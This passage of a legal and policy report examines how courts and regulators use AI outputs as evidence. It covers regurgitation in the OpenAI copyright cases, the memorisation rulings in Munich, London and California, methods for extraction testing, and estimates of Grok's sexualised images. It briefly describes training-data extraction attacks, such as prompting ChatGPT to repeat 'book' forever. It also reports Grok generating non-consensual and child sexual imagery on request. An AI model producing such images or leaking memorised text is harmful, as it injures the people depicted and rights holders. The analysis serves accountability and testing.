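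Even a very low rate of regurgitation can produce many copies when a product is widely used. The publishers say OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of ChatGPT logs. At 1.2 instances per million, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 instances of regurgitated news text, most probably no longer than a few dozen words.

### Prompts about 710 articles

The 68,000 outputs about randomly chosen articles included about 96 for each article. They were not independent trials, because a model that has not memorised an article will fail to regurgitate it all 96 times. The rule of three assumes independence, so the 95% upper bound it gives for the regurgitation rate, about 0.004% or one output in 23,000, is too low.

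Treating each article as a single trial gives an upper bound of 3/710, or about 0.42%. At that rate, these prompts could elicit regurgitation of as many as 45,000 of the 10.8 million articles. The effective number of trials is between 710 and 68,000, depending on how closely related the outputs about each article are. The study can't narrow that range because it produced no regurgitation, so there were no instances to check for clustering in particular articles.

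Random selection is appropriate for estimating the risk for an average article, but it is a poor way to find the articles at greatest risk. PPC Land reports from OpenAI's brief that two-thirds of the Times works in the suit appeared before 1981, and that the works include sports results from 1941. OpenAI identifies repetition in the training data as one of the main causes of memorisation, and old sports results are unlikely to appear on many websites. The result is therefore compatible with Exhibit J, whose 100 articles were not a random sample.

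### Attempts to force regurgitation

OpenAI's own expert used adversarial prompts to get ChatGPT to regurgitate parts of articles. He tried more than 9,400 prompts on 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' 19 outlets, and recovered an average of 2.3% of the content. That average could mean 2.3% of every article, or 44% of one article and nothing from the other 18. The second result would give that article's owner a much stronger complaint. Only one of the 19 articles came from the Times, the lead plaintiff.

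Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, along with unreleased GPT models and settings available only through the API. They extracted part of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works and, on average, less than 4.4% of the text of each. The prompts covered a huge number of articles, although OpenAI calls these attempts extreme. If the three groups own ten million of the 10.8 million works and their experts tested them all, they used only about 25 prompts per article, compared with about 495 for OpenAI's expert. On the same assumption, 2.6% would be up to 260,000 articles.

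PPC Land reports that OpenAI compares the 4.4% with the 16% that plaintiffs' experts extracted in an earlier case over Google Books, which Google won. The comparison is relevant to how much of a work a determined user could obtain, but much less informative about how much the models have memorised.

The plaintiffs' expert mostly gave the models passages from the plaintiffs' books and instructed them to continue word for word. The longest continuous match was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, which OpenAI points out is only 0.62% of the book. The match is still strong evidence of memorisation, because it is about 50 times as long as the usual minimum for counting a match as extraction.

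The same figure puts no upper limit on what the models have memorised. Liu and colleagues got GPT-4o, one of the seven models in the litigation, to reproduce long stretches of some books only after fine-tuning it. A different method may therefore reveal more memorised text than five million prompts of one kind.

OpenAI has a better argument about the market for books. A person who has to paste in part of a book to get the next part probably has a copy already, and is unlikely to use ChatGPT instead of buying one. This affects how much harm the regurgitation causes, but not whether the model has memorised the text.

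### The dispute over the chat logs

The publishers argue that OpenAI distorted the evidence from real conversations. They originally asked for 120 million logs from December 2022 to November 2024, but agreed to accept 20 million as a first step after OpenAI said a larger sample would be too burdensome. The sample OpenAI delivered in December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, and Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the main period for gathering evidence ended. The publishers say it still hid some of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search.

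In their sanctions motion of July 2026, News Plaintiffs also say that OpenAI kept deleting logs after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them, and that it therefore had to replace more than a million of the conversations selected for the sample. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs describe the total as 10% of the sample, or over two million logs, but their two figures add up to at least 1.73 million, or 8.7%.

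The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. They also want the jury to hear about the deletions. They say OpenAI told the court it lacked the tools to search the content of large sets of logs, even though it had already built such tools and had assembled 78 million conversations, stripped of personal details, by June 2023.

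OpenAI rejects this account. It accuses the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and says it spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on providing evidence (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also argues that the motion rests on routine practices and a mischaracterisation of events (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). OpenAI has defended its resistance to handing over the logs as protecting users' privacy.

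The replacements alone are unlikely to have hidden frequent regurgitation. If two million of the original conversations were missing and contained regurgitation ten times as often as the rest, the intended sample would have had about 46 instances instead of 24, or 2.3 per million conversations. For the rate to reach even 10 per million (0.001%), the missing conversations would have had to contain regurgitation about 74 times as often as the rest.

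The effect of deletions before sampling is harder to assess. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed billions of logs because users had deleted their chats or turned off ChatGPT's history. If people who use ChatGPT to get around paywalls are more likely to do this, such use will be underrepresented in the surviving logs, and a larger sample of those logs would have the same bias.

The replacements may also matter more for text that ChatGPT fetches from the web than for memorised text. The publishers say that the final sample has too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up their articles online, and that the 88 million older logs have none. Rijo reports on a brief by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that supports neither side. The foundation argues that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

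### Testing under realistic conditions

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues that the purpose of AI training should be judged by what the models produce in realistic use. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), filed in support of neither party, relies on the principle that copying does not replace the original if it never communicates the author's expression to a new audience. He says such copying is fair use if it does not significantly harm the market. On this view, the 20 million conversations are much better evidence than the 250 million adversarial prompts, because almost nobody uses ChatGPT the way the experts did.

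This is a sensible standard for deciding whether ChatGPT replaces newspapers and books for ordinary readers. It would also stop a plaintiff from winning because of one output that took thousands of attempts to obtain.

However, realistic conditions are partly under OpenAI's control. Its books brief describes training the models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and a filter that checks answers against passages the models are especially likely to regurgitate. According to MediaPost, the publishers say that after they sued, OpenAI added filters to make their content harder to elicit. Low regurgitation rates measured with these safeguards on are evidence about the whole system, and the model may still have memorised the articles. They are also poor evidence of what users saw before OpenAI added the filters, though older logs could show this where they survive.

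It is also unclear which uses count as realistic. Software developers who pay for the API may routinely use a setting that is unavailable in ChatGPT. People trying to read paywalled articles are realistic users too, although they may be a tiny share of the total.

Class Plaintiffs also cite precedents that require a court to consider the market harm that would follow if the same conduct became "unrestricted and widespread". OpenAI's low rate may depend on safeguards that other developers would not adopt. But this argument requires evidence about what models do without those safeguards. The older logs are the closest thing to such evidence in the public figures, and they suggest that regurgitation in ordinary chats was rare then too.

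### Rulings so far

Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the litigation, has made only preliminary rulings about outputs. In 2025 he rejected the claim in the Times case that ChatGPT infringes articles by summarising the facts in them, which helps explain why the experts concentrate on matching words. Loeb & Loeb (2025) report that in the authors' case he held that the complaint adequately alleged actual copying, because it said that OpenAI had access to the books and that ChatGPT's outputs were based on them. He also agreed to consider outputs that the authors had not attached to their complaint. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would be enough if true, so the ruling did not establish how often ChatGPT copies anything.

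OpenAI says that in October 2026 the court granted its motion over a study that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded without disclosing it, and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 instances on 23 October, when it opposed the publishers' own motion for summary judgment. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) notes that that motion covers only training. Stein had not ruled on summary judgment by 2 November, according to Rijo, and in late November OpenAI's list of developments in the case still showed no decision on it or on the publishers' request for sanctions.

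## How courts reason from outputs to what a model contains

Courts in Munich, London and California have ruled on cases in which a model's outputs were part of the evidence. They reached different results, largely because they were answering different questions. The Munich court had to decide whether OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, and the London court whether an image generator was an unlawful copy of photographs. In California, outputs mattered mainly as evidence of harm to the market for the authors' books.

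### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost verbatim, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. GEMA produced the evidence itself. SUISA, its Swiss counterpart, reports in *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) that ChatGPT gave complete lyrics in response to very simple prompts. According to Chambers, OpenAI answered that its models store no specific texts and only reflect statistical patterns.

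On 11 November 2025 the court ruled for GEMA on nearly everything. It first found as a fact that the models had memorised the lyrics. According to the legal blog TechnoLlama, the court reached this finding because the lyrics were in the training data, parts of them appeared in the outputs, and the matches were too long and complex to be a coincidence. Extraction researchers draw the same inference from long matches if the product can't search the web.

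The court then held that memorising a text counts as reproducing it under German copyright law. According to the headnotes in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the model holds the work in a physical form through which people can perceive it indirectly. PwC adds that the court thought it irrelevant that the model stores the lyrics only as probabilities. The text and data mining exception covers copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but the court held that it does not cover the training itself.

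Responsibility for the outputs also depended on the prompts being simple. LG München I accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an infringing answer, but not to one who makes a simple request. A plaintiff who needed thousands of elaborate prompts would have a weaker claim over the outputs, even if those prompts proved just as clearly that the model had memorised the text.

Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA won an injunction, damages and a right to information from OpenAI. GEMA lost a claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people. The case has gone to Munich's higher regional court, and Lemley and Cooper describe it as still under appeal in 2026.

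### Photographs and watermarks in London

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The main remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or distributed.

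The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this claim on 4 November 2025. According to CMS, she accepted that a model can in principle be an "article" under the relevant law. But she found that Stable Diffusion stored none of the works in the case. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

Simple arithmetic supports the judge for most images. Lemley and Cooper quote Emad Mostaque, Stability's former chief executive, who said in 2022 that the company had compressed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, and a single colour pixel normally takes three. But this is only an average, and researchers have extracted close copies of 94 heavily duplicated training images from Stable Diffusion. The ruling is therefore a finding about Getty's works on the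 evidence at that trial, and a poor basis for saying that image models never store images.

Getty did better with a trade mark claim based on synthetic pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated with Getty's watermarks on them. CMS describes this success as narrow, covering isolated, historic examples of the iStock watermark and, for version 2.1 of the model, the Getty Images watermark. The legal news site Mondaq reports that the judge held Stability responsible, not the user who typed the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data.

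A watermark in a generated image is good evidence that the training data contained watermarked pictures, but almost no evidence that the model holds any particular photograph, because the same mark appears on a huge number of them. Under trade mark law, Getty only had to show that the mark appeared on outputs in the UK in a way that could confuse customers, and a few examples were enough.

In December 2025 Smith refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks and gave Getty permission to appeal on copyright. She called the copyright issue "a pure question of law" with a real prospect of success (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy, so it could win the appeal without proving that the weights hold any of its photographs. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that such a win might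 affect only the downloadable model, because the weights of the web version stayed on servers outside the UK.

Artists are bringing a similar case against Stability in California. The court dismissed their original claim that the model was an infringing derivative work, meaning an adaptation of their pictures. In *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (April 2026), Dunning and Bepko expected motions that could decide the case later that year.

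### Fifty tokens in California

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. In 2023 Judge Vincent Chhabria dismissed their theory that the models themselves were infringing derivative works, calling it "nonsensical." When he ruled on fair use in June 2025, he considered the models' outputs because a model that reproduces a book might replace it in the market.

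Both sides tested how much text Llama would reproduce. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), describes the results:

- Meta's expert used prompts designed to force regurgitation and could not get any model to output more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books.
- The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests, using the Llama model that was most prone to regurgitation. She also testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

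Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books, and that it could not output "enough text from the plaintiffs' books to matter". He called the plaintiffs' argument about these snippets a clear loser. This is a sensible conclusion about sales, since a 50-token snippet is only about 37 words.

An exact 50-token match is usually the minimum for claiming extraction, so the same 60% success rate would be strong evidence that Llama had memorised some passages, provided the prompts didn't supply the text. The apparent ceiling of 50 tokens would also be less informative if the tests stopped there, as extraction tests usually do.

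Meta had trained its models not to output memorised text, and Chhabria thought this had worked. That is less reassuring for Llama than for a closed product, because anyone can download Llama's weights and train them further, which could undo this.

J. K. Rowling, who was not a plaintiff, might have had much better evidence than the plaintiffs, because Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. When Lemley and Cooper gave the same model the opening of Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, it wrote a different story, though it correctly named the hero, James Stark, whose name was not in the prompt. The model had evidently learned something about the book, but this output is not evidence that it had memorised the text.

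Chhabria ruled for Meta on training but stressed that his decision bound only the thirteen authors who sued. He thought they might have won by showing that AI-written books would flood the market, but they had offered no evidence of this. Their separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them was still undecided. Dunning and Bepko reported in April 2026 that no federal appeals court had yet ruled on fair use in AI training.

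### Whether a memorised work is a copy

No US court has decided whether a model can contain a copy, in the legal sense, of a work it has memorised. Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a physical object that holds a work in a stable enough form for people to perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. The US Copyright Office has said that weights can meet this definition, though Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no cases.

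In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that a model is a copy of any work it has memorised. They reason that if someone can extract a near-exact copy of a substantial part of a work from a model, and the text was not in the prompt, it must be in the weights. They take no position on whether such copies are illegal and accept that some may be fair use.

Cooper and Grimmelmann developed the argument partly in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had joked that a toothpick contains today's *New York Times* if you measure it precisely enough and decode the result. They answer that all the information in Cowen's example comes from the decoding instructions. Similarly, a program that only repeats its prompt can "produce" any article without having memorised it. ChatGPT, by contrast, continued *Times* articles beyond the text in the prompt.

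They don't think it matters that extraction sometimes fails, since a jukebox that plays the chosen record only half the time still contains the record. But they think the chance of success must be high enough to rule out coincidence, not just above zero, because even a monkey at a typewriter has some chance of producing *A Tale of Two Cities*.

Cooper takes a different position in the later article with Lemley, who has represented Meta and Stability AI but had no clients as of July 2026. Lemley and Cooper agree that extraction proves memorisation, but they predict that courts will find a copy in the legal sense only if people can extract the work with relatively little effort.

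The reasoning starts from a flaw in the copyright statute. Read literally, the statute covers only copies made with the author's permission, so no copy could ever infringe. Courts ignore this literal reading, but the flaw means that the wording alone can't settle hard cases.

Lemley and Cooper therefore compare models with other technologies. Microsoft Word contains every letter needed for *Hamlet*, but a user would have to type the whole play to get it out, so nobody would say that Word contains *Hamlet*. A compressed photograph is a copy because a computer can reliably restore it. They think Llama's version of Harry Potter is close to the photograph, because a few opening words are enough to produce the book every time. *Sandman Slim* is at the other extreme, since thousands of attempts recovered no significant part of it.

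They find their own answer unsatisfying as policy. A model that contains a copy would infringe, unless a defence applied, even if nobody ever saw the copied text. Developers who publish their weights would face greater liability because every download would make another copy, although publishing the weights does not make the models more harmful. A court could also order a developer to destroy the model, and removing one work from the weights may be impossible. The result could change while the model stayed the same, because a better extraction method might make a hard-to-recover text easy to recover.

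Lemley and Cooper would prefer a law based on whether a model's outputs infringe. Without one, they suggest that courts could treat a copy that nobody can practically extract from the model as too trivial to count, or excuse it as fair use.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues for a third position, that extraction can't show whether a model contains a copy. Lemley and Cooper describe its analogy with brain scans, in which a scan may contain information about a picture someone is looking at, but a separate program has to reconstruct the picture. They reply that extraction involves no separate program, because the model itself writes the text. This is a good reply when the tester has ruled out the prompt as the source of the text.

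### A passage that appears once in a thousand tries

Suppose a model is given 50 tokens of a novel and produces the next 50 exactly in one of every thousand attempts. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's test, the model almost certainly contains a copy of that passage. Lemley and Cooper report that passages from closely matched books published after training had probabilities no higher than 10^−16, so a probability of one in a thousand is far too high to be a coincidence.

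Lemley and Cooper see arguments on both sides. If the model contains the one output in 1,000 that matches, it may seem to contain the other 999 as well. By that logic, a file small enough for one computer would hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. But each of the other outputs might have only a 1 in 100 million chance of appearing. The memorised passage would then be 100,000 times more likely than any of them, which would clearly set it apart. They tentatively conclude that there is probably no legal copy if extraction takes thousands of attempts.

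The trouble with this conclusion is that the number of attempts depends on the decoder as well as on the weights. Two passages can each appear about once in a thousand random attempts for very different reasons:

- The model might give each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 87%. Since 0.87^50 is about 0.001, random sampling rarely produces the whole passage. A decoder that always takes the most probable token produces it every time.
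- The model might be certain of 49 tokens and give the other one a probability of 0.1%. The same decoder would always choose a wrong token at that point and never produce the passage.

Lemley and Cooper recognise that non-random decoders can often recover a text whose probability is only 0.1%, and would treat such a text as easy to extract. A court applying their test could therefore find that a model contains a copy of the first passage but not of the second, even though random sampling is equally likely to produce either. The court would have to decide which decoders and how much expertise count as "relatively little effort".

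Cooper and Grimmelmann's test is better for deciding what a model contains, because it treats the two passages alike. The effort needed to extract text is more relevant to harm. At these odds of about one in 1,000, recovering a novel of 100,000 tokens, or 2,000 passages of 50 tokens, would take about two million attempts. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that the frequency of memorised outputs should affect fair use and damages.

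The rulings so far only hint at how courts would treat a match that appears in one test in a thousand. The Munich court's view that storage as probabilities is still storage would favour finding a copy. But its evidence came from simple prompts, and Mondaq quotes a passage putting the probabilities of the memorised tokens at "often close to 100%". In Kadrey, a 50-token match in 60% of tests was not enough to show market harm, so a much rarer match would have been even weaker evidence.

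### What makes an extraction test credible

Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a claim about extraction has to specify the kind of input, the kind of output and the probability that one produces the other. A screenshot of one matching answer usually doesn't show that probability. To estimate it, an expert needs to record every prompt and output, including the failures, along with the model version, the decoder settings and whether the product could search the web.

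The settings matter because some, such as a very high temperature, can hide memorised text. The record should also include the random seed, the starting number for the computer's "random" choices. The other side's expert can usually reproduce the output with the same model, prompt, settings and seed.

A control can show whether output text came from the prompt. When Cooper and Grimmelmann told ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, it did so, but it did equally well with a parody they had just written.

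They contrast this with an experiment led by Google DeepMind researchers, who asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "book" forever. It eventually switched to other text, including a near-exact biography of the novelist Holly Black. The prompt contained only the repeated word, so it could not have supplied the biography. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data for about $200 and confirmed them against nine terabytes of web text.

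OpenAI soon changed ChatGPT to resist this method, so later testers could not simply repeat the experiment on the live product. Stability had retired every relevant version of its model by December 2025. When a company controls the only copy of a model, a plaintiff needs dated records and may need a court order to preserve the old weights. Publicly released weights avoid this problem, and Lemley and Cooper got the same Harry Potter text from Llama on each kind of hardware they tried.

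In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side that calls an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not to meet four conditions: it will help the judge or jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it uses reliable methods, and it applies them reliably to the case. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, judges may also consider whether the method is testable, how often it produces errors, and whether experts have reviewed and accepted it.

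An extraction test with well-matched controls has a good chance of meeting these conditions, because the controls give an estimate of its error rate. A count of five-word matches with no controls would be much easier to challenge. Lemley and Cooper warn that some published studies of "extraction" do not meet the standard needed to rule out chance.

German judges weigh evidence more freely. Under section 286 of the code of civil procedure, the Munich court could compare the lyrics with the models' outputs and conclude from that comparison that the models had memorised the lyrics.

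### Who has to prove what

A US copyright plaintiff has to prove copying, so an author who claims that a model contains a book needs evidence that the book is there. If every extraction attempt fails, the author will probably lose, even though the model may have memorised text that nobody has extracted.

Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to prove it. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Chhabria noted that authors need not prove market harm, although they may have to identify the markets at risk. Uncertainty about how often a model's outputs replace the originals should in principle count against the developer, but the authors in that case lost partly because they had no evidence to counter Meta's.

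Gathering that evidence takes a lot of computation. Lemley and Cooper report that testing about 0.1% of the books in the Books3 collection on Llama models took more than a year of GPU time. Most authors whose books are in the collection have no test results to bring to court.

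## Enforcement against products for what they generate

In copyright cases, outputs are often evidence of what a model's weights hold. A regulator that objects to a product often doesn't need to establish what the weights hold, because the output itself may break the law or contradict the company's advertising. One image can prove that a product generates illegal material, but showing how much it generates requires estimating a rate. In an advertising case, the regulator may need to show only that the seller lacked adequate tests to support its claim.

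### Counting Grok's images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on Musk's social network, X, where it posts images that users request. In late December 2025, after X added a one-click button for editing posted pictures, users began asking Grok to undress real people in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

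*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, gives the most widely quoted estimate of the harm. The group's researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the full total. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

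Random error barely affects the first figure. Its 95% confidence interval is 65% plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, or about 31,000 images either way. The second figure is less certain because it is based on only 101 images, and its interval is about 19,000 to 28,000 images.

The AI tool's mistakes could matter more. The Center gives it an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the tool flags:

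F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The true number of sexualised images is the number flagged, times precision, divided by recall. If all the tool's mistakes were false alarms, an F1 of 95% would mean a precision of 90.5%, and the true total would be about 2.7 million. If all its mistakes were misses, the true total would be about 3.3 million. The tool's mistakes could therefore have shifted the estimate by 300,000 in either direction, ten times the random error, although false alarms and misses probably partly cancel out.

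People checked the images of children that the AI-assisted process had found, which removes false alarms but can't recover images the process missed. The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, so the count may be too low. It is still an estimate, not a minimum. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the Center did not claim that this was a minimum or that all the images were illegal. Its definition of "sexualised" includes people in swimwear.

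Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for the *New York Times*. They ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The samples are too large for chance to explain the gap between this figure and the Center's 65%. The *Times* counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while the Center counted everyone.

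Other estimates vary even more. TechSpot reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share at 85%. According to Indicator, the detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, whereas the Center's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks tried to count images made without consent in the stream it observed, but the Center didn't look at consent. The Center had neither the prompts nor the original pictures, so its 3 million may include images of consenting adults and of people who don't exist.

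According to The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X*, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. That is good evidence that many of the images had real victims. But the share applies only to the posts the researcher collected, not to everything Grok produced, so multiplying it by 4.6 million would be a mistake.

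These studies also can't show how often Grok refused. Grok would produce 3 million sexualised images if users made 3 million requests and it granted them all, or if they made 30 million and it refused 90%. Anyone judging the safeguards needs the requests as well as the images, and outsiders depend on X for much of that data. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into non-consensual sexual images on the platform.

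### Retesting after the announced fixes

X restricted Grok's image feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and on 14 January it announced limits on editing pictures of real people to undress them. A single edit of this kind made after the announcement is enough to show that the fix is incomplete, so journalists could check X's claims with very few attempts.

Futurism reports that after the first restriction, *Wired* found that the web version of Grok was still generating graphic non-consensual images for free. After the second, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account on X mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

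Finding an old image online is much weaker evidence about whether a fix worked. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on 15 January. This shows that removal was slow, but Grok had made those images before the restrictions. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June. Unless someone can date those images, they don't prove that Grok was still producing such material.

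*X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) says the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in September that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material. The *New York Times* separately found users sharing such material on X, including some that authorities had already flagged. The first finding concerns Grok's abilities and safeguards, while the second concerns X's moderation and would be a problem even without Grok.

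### What regulators did with the evidence

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January after what it called widespread reports. Ofcom is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and took proportionate measures to stop users encountering it (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Grok's outputs show that the risk was real, but proving that Grok made an illegal image would not settle the case. Ofcom also needs to know what X knew and did, and has used its legal powers to demand information.

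Ofcom also ran its own tests. Its *Transparency notice* (2023), which it keeps updating, says that its researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts to study X and Grok on X in February and March 2026. A regulator using its own accounts can record both the successes and the failed attempts, while a collection of posted images leaves out the failures.

The investigation covers X but not xAI, the company that made the model. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. UK law treats an AI image that a user shares on a social network like any other post, but it does not cover every chatbot. The law firm Katten explains that a chatbot is exempt if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. The last condition is an inability claim,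 so one pornographic output would refute it. But if the law covers a chatbot only because it generates pornography, its provider mainly has to check users' ages, which doesn't protect an adult whose photograph someone has altered.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and the related complaints procedures. It had discovered that accounts that hadn't passed an age check could access some pornography on X, but only under specific conditions not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom made no finding on it. By early December, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out its case and let X respond. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

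The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, when the Commission opens formal proceedings, it takes over from national regulators on the same potential breaches. Much of the evidence comes from X's own documents. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, the missing assessment could be a breach regardless of how many images Grok made, although the millions of images make it much harder to call the risk remote.

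The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools began to apply that week, and Vergnolle questions whether new rules are more useful than enforcing existing ones.

California acted faster and on less precise evidence. On 16 January its attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the images and to report on its progress within five days. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites news reports and an unnamed analysis of 20,000 images made between Christmas and New Year's, more than half of which showed people in minimal clothing. That analysis is separate from the Center's study, which covered later dates and came out six days after the letter. A rough figure was enough because California law prohibits individual images, regardless of how common they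 are.

US officials also argue that xAI gave Grok this ability intentionally. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* says that xAI "purposely designed Grok with the capability to produce explicit material". The company had advertised a "spicy mode" for such content, so nobody needs to test Grok to prove that it can make it. The advertising doesn't prove the more serious accusation, that xAI intended Grok to make explicit images of people without their consent.

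*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued in November. The headline of Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) suggests that these suits also rely on the product's design. Clubic reports that SpaceX, in a filing for its stock market listing, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

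### Tests that are illegal to run

Journalists could check whether Grok still undressed adults by asking it to, but they couldn't lawfully run the same test for child sexual abuse imagery, because the test would create an illegal image if the model complied. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, a term that covers realistic computer-generated images. Good motives are not a general defence. A researcher who hoped the model would refuse could still commit an offence if it didn't.

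Outsiders therefore have to rely on weaker evidence. They can test whether a model refuses to make sexual images of adults, but a model might allow those and still block images of children, or block both most of the time and fail on unusual requests. They can also wait for illegal images to appear. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material under an agreement with police and prosecutors, said people had used Grok's app to make sexual imagery of children. Such an image is useful evidence if investigators can tell which product made it, but it doesn't show how often the model refuses such requests, and it comes too late to prevent the harm.

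In November 2025, weeks before the Grok scandal, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate AI developers and child protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers. These testers could check a model's safeguards against child sexual abuse imagery, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images without breaking the law.

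The main benefit of this scheme is that it would allow testing before release, when a developer can still retrain the model. Authorised testers could also record failures properly and measure how often they occur. But the proposal protects only the people whom ministers designate, so journalists and most academics would still have to take the results on trust. And if testers found no failures, that would not prove the model is incapable of them.

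US federal law had no exemption for safety testing when the Grok scandal began. It bans producing or knowingly possessing child sexual abuse imagery, including computer-generated pictures indistinguishable from photographs of a real child and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that some wholly virtual images are protected speech if they are not obscene. Testers can't safely rely on that ruling, because they can't be sure in advance what an image will look like or whether it will resemble a real child. American developers who want to test thoroughly have had to depend on prosecutors choosing not to charge them.

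### Claims that sellers cannot support

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for factual claims before advertising them, including claims about what a product can do. The evidence required depends on the claim, the harm if it is false and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, such as a test result, the company needs at least that much evidence. The FTC can win a case by showing that the company lacked adequate evidence that the product works, without showing that the product fails.

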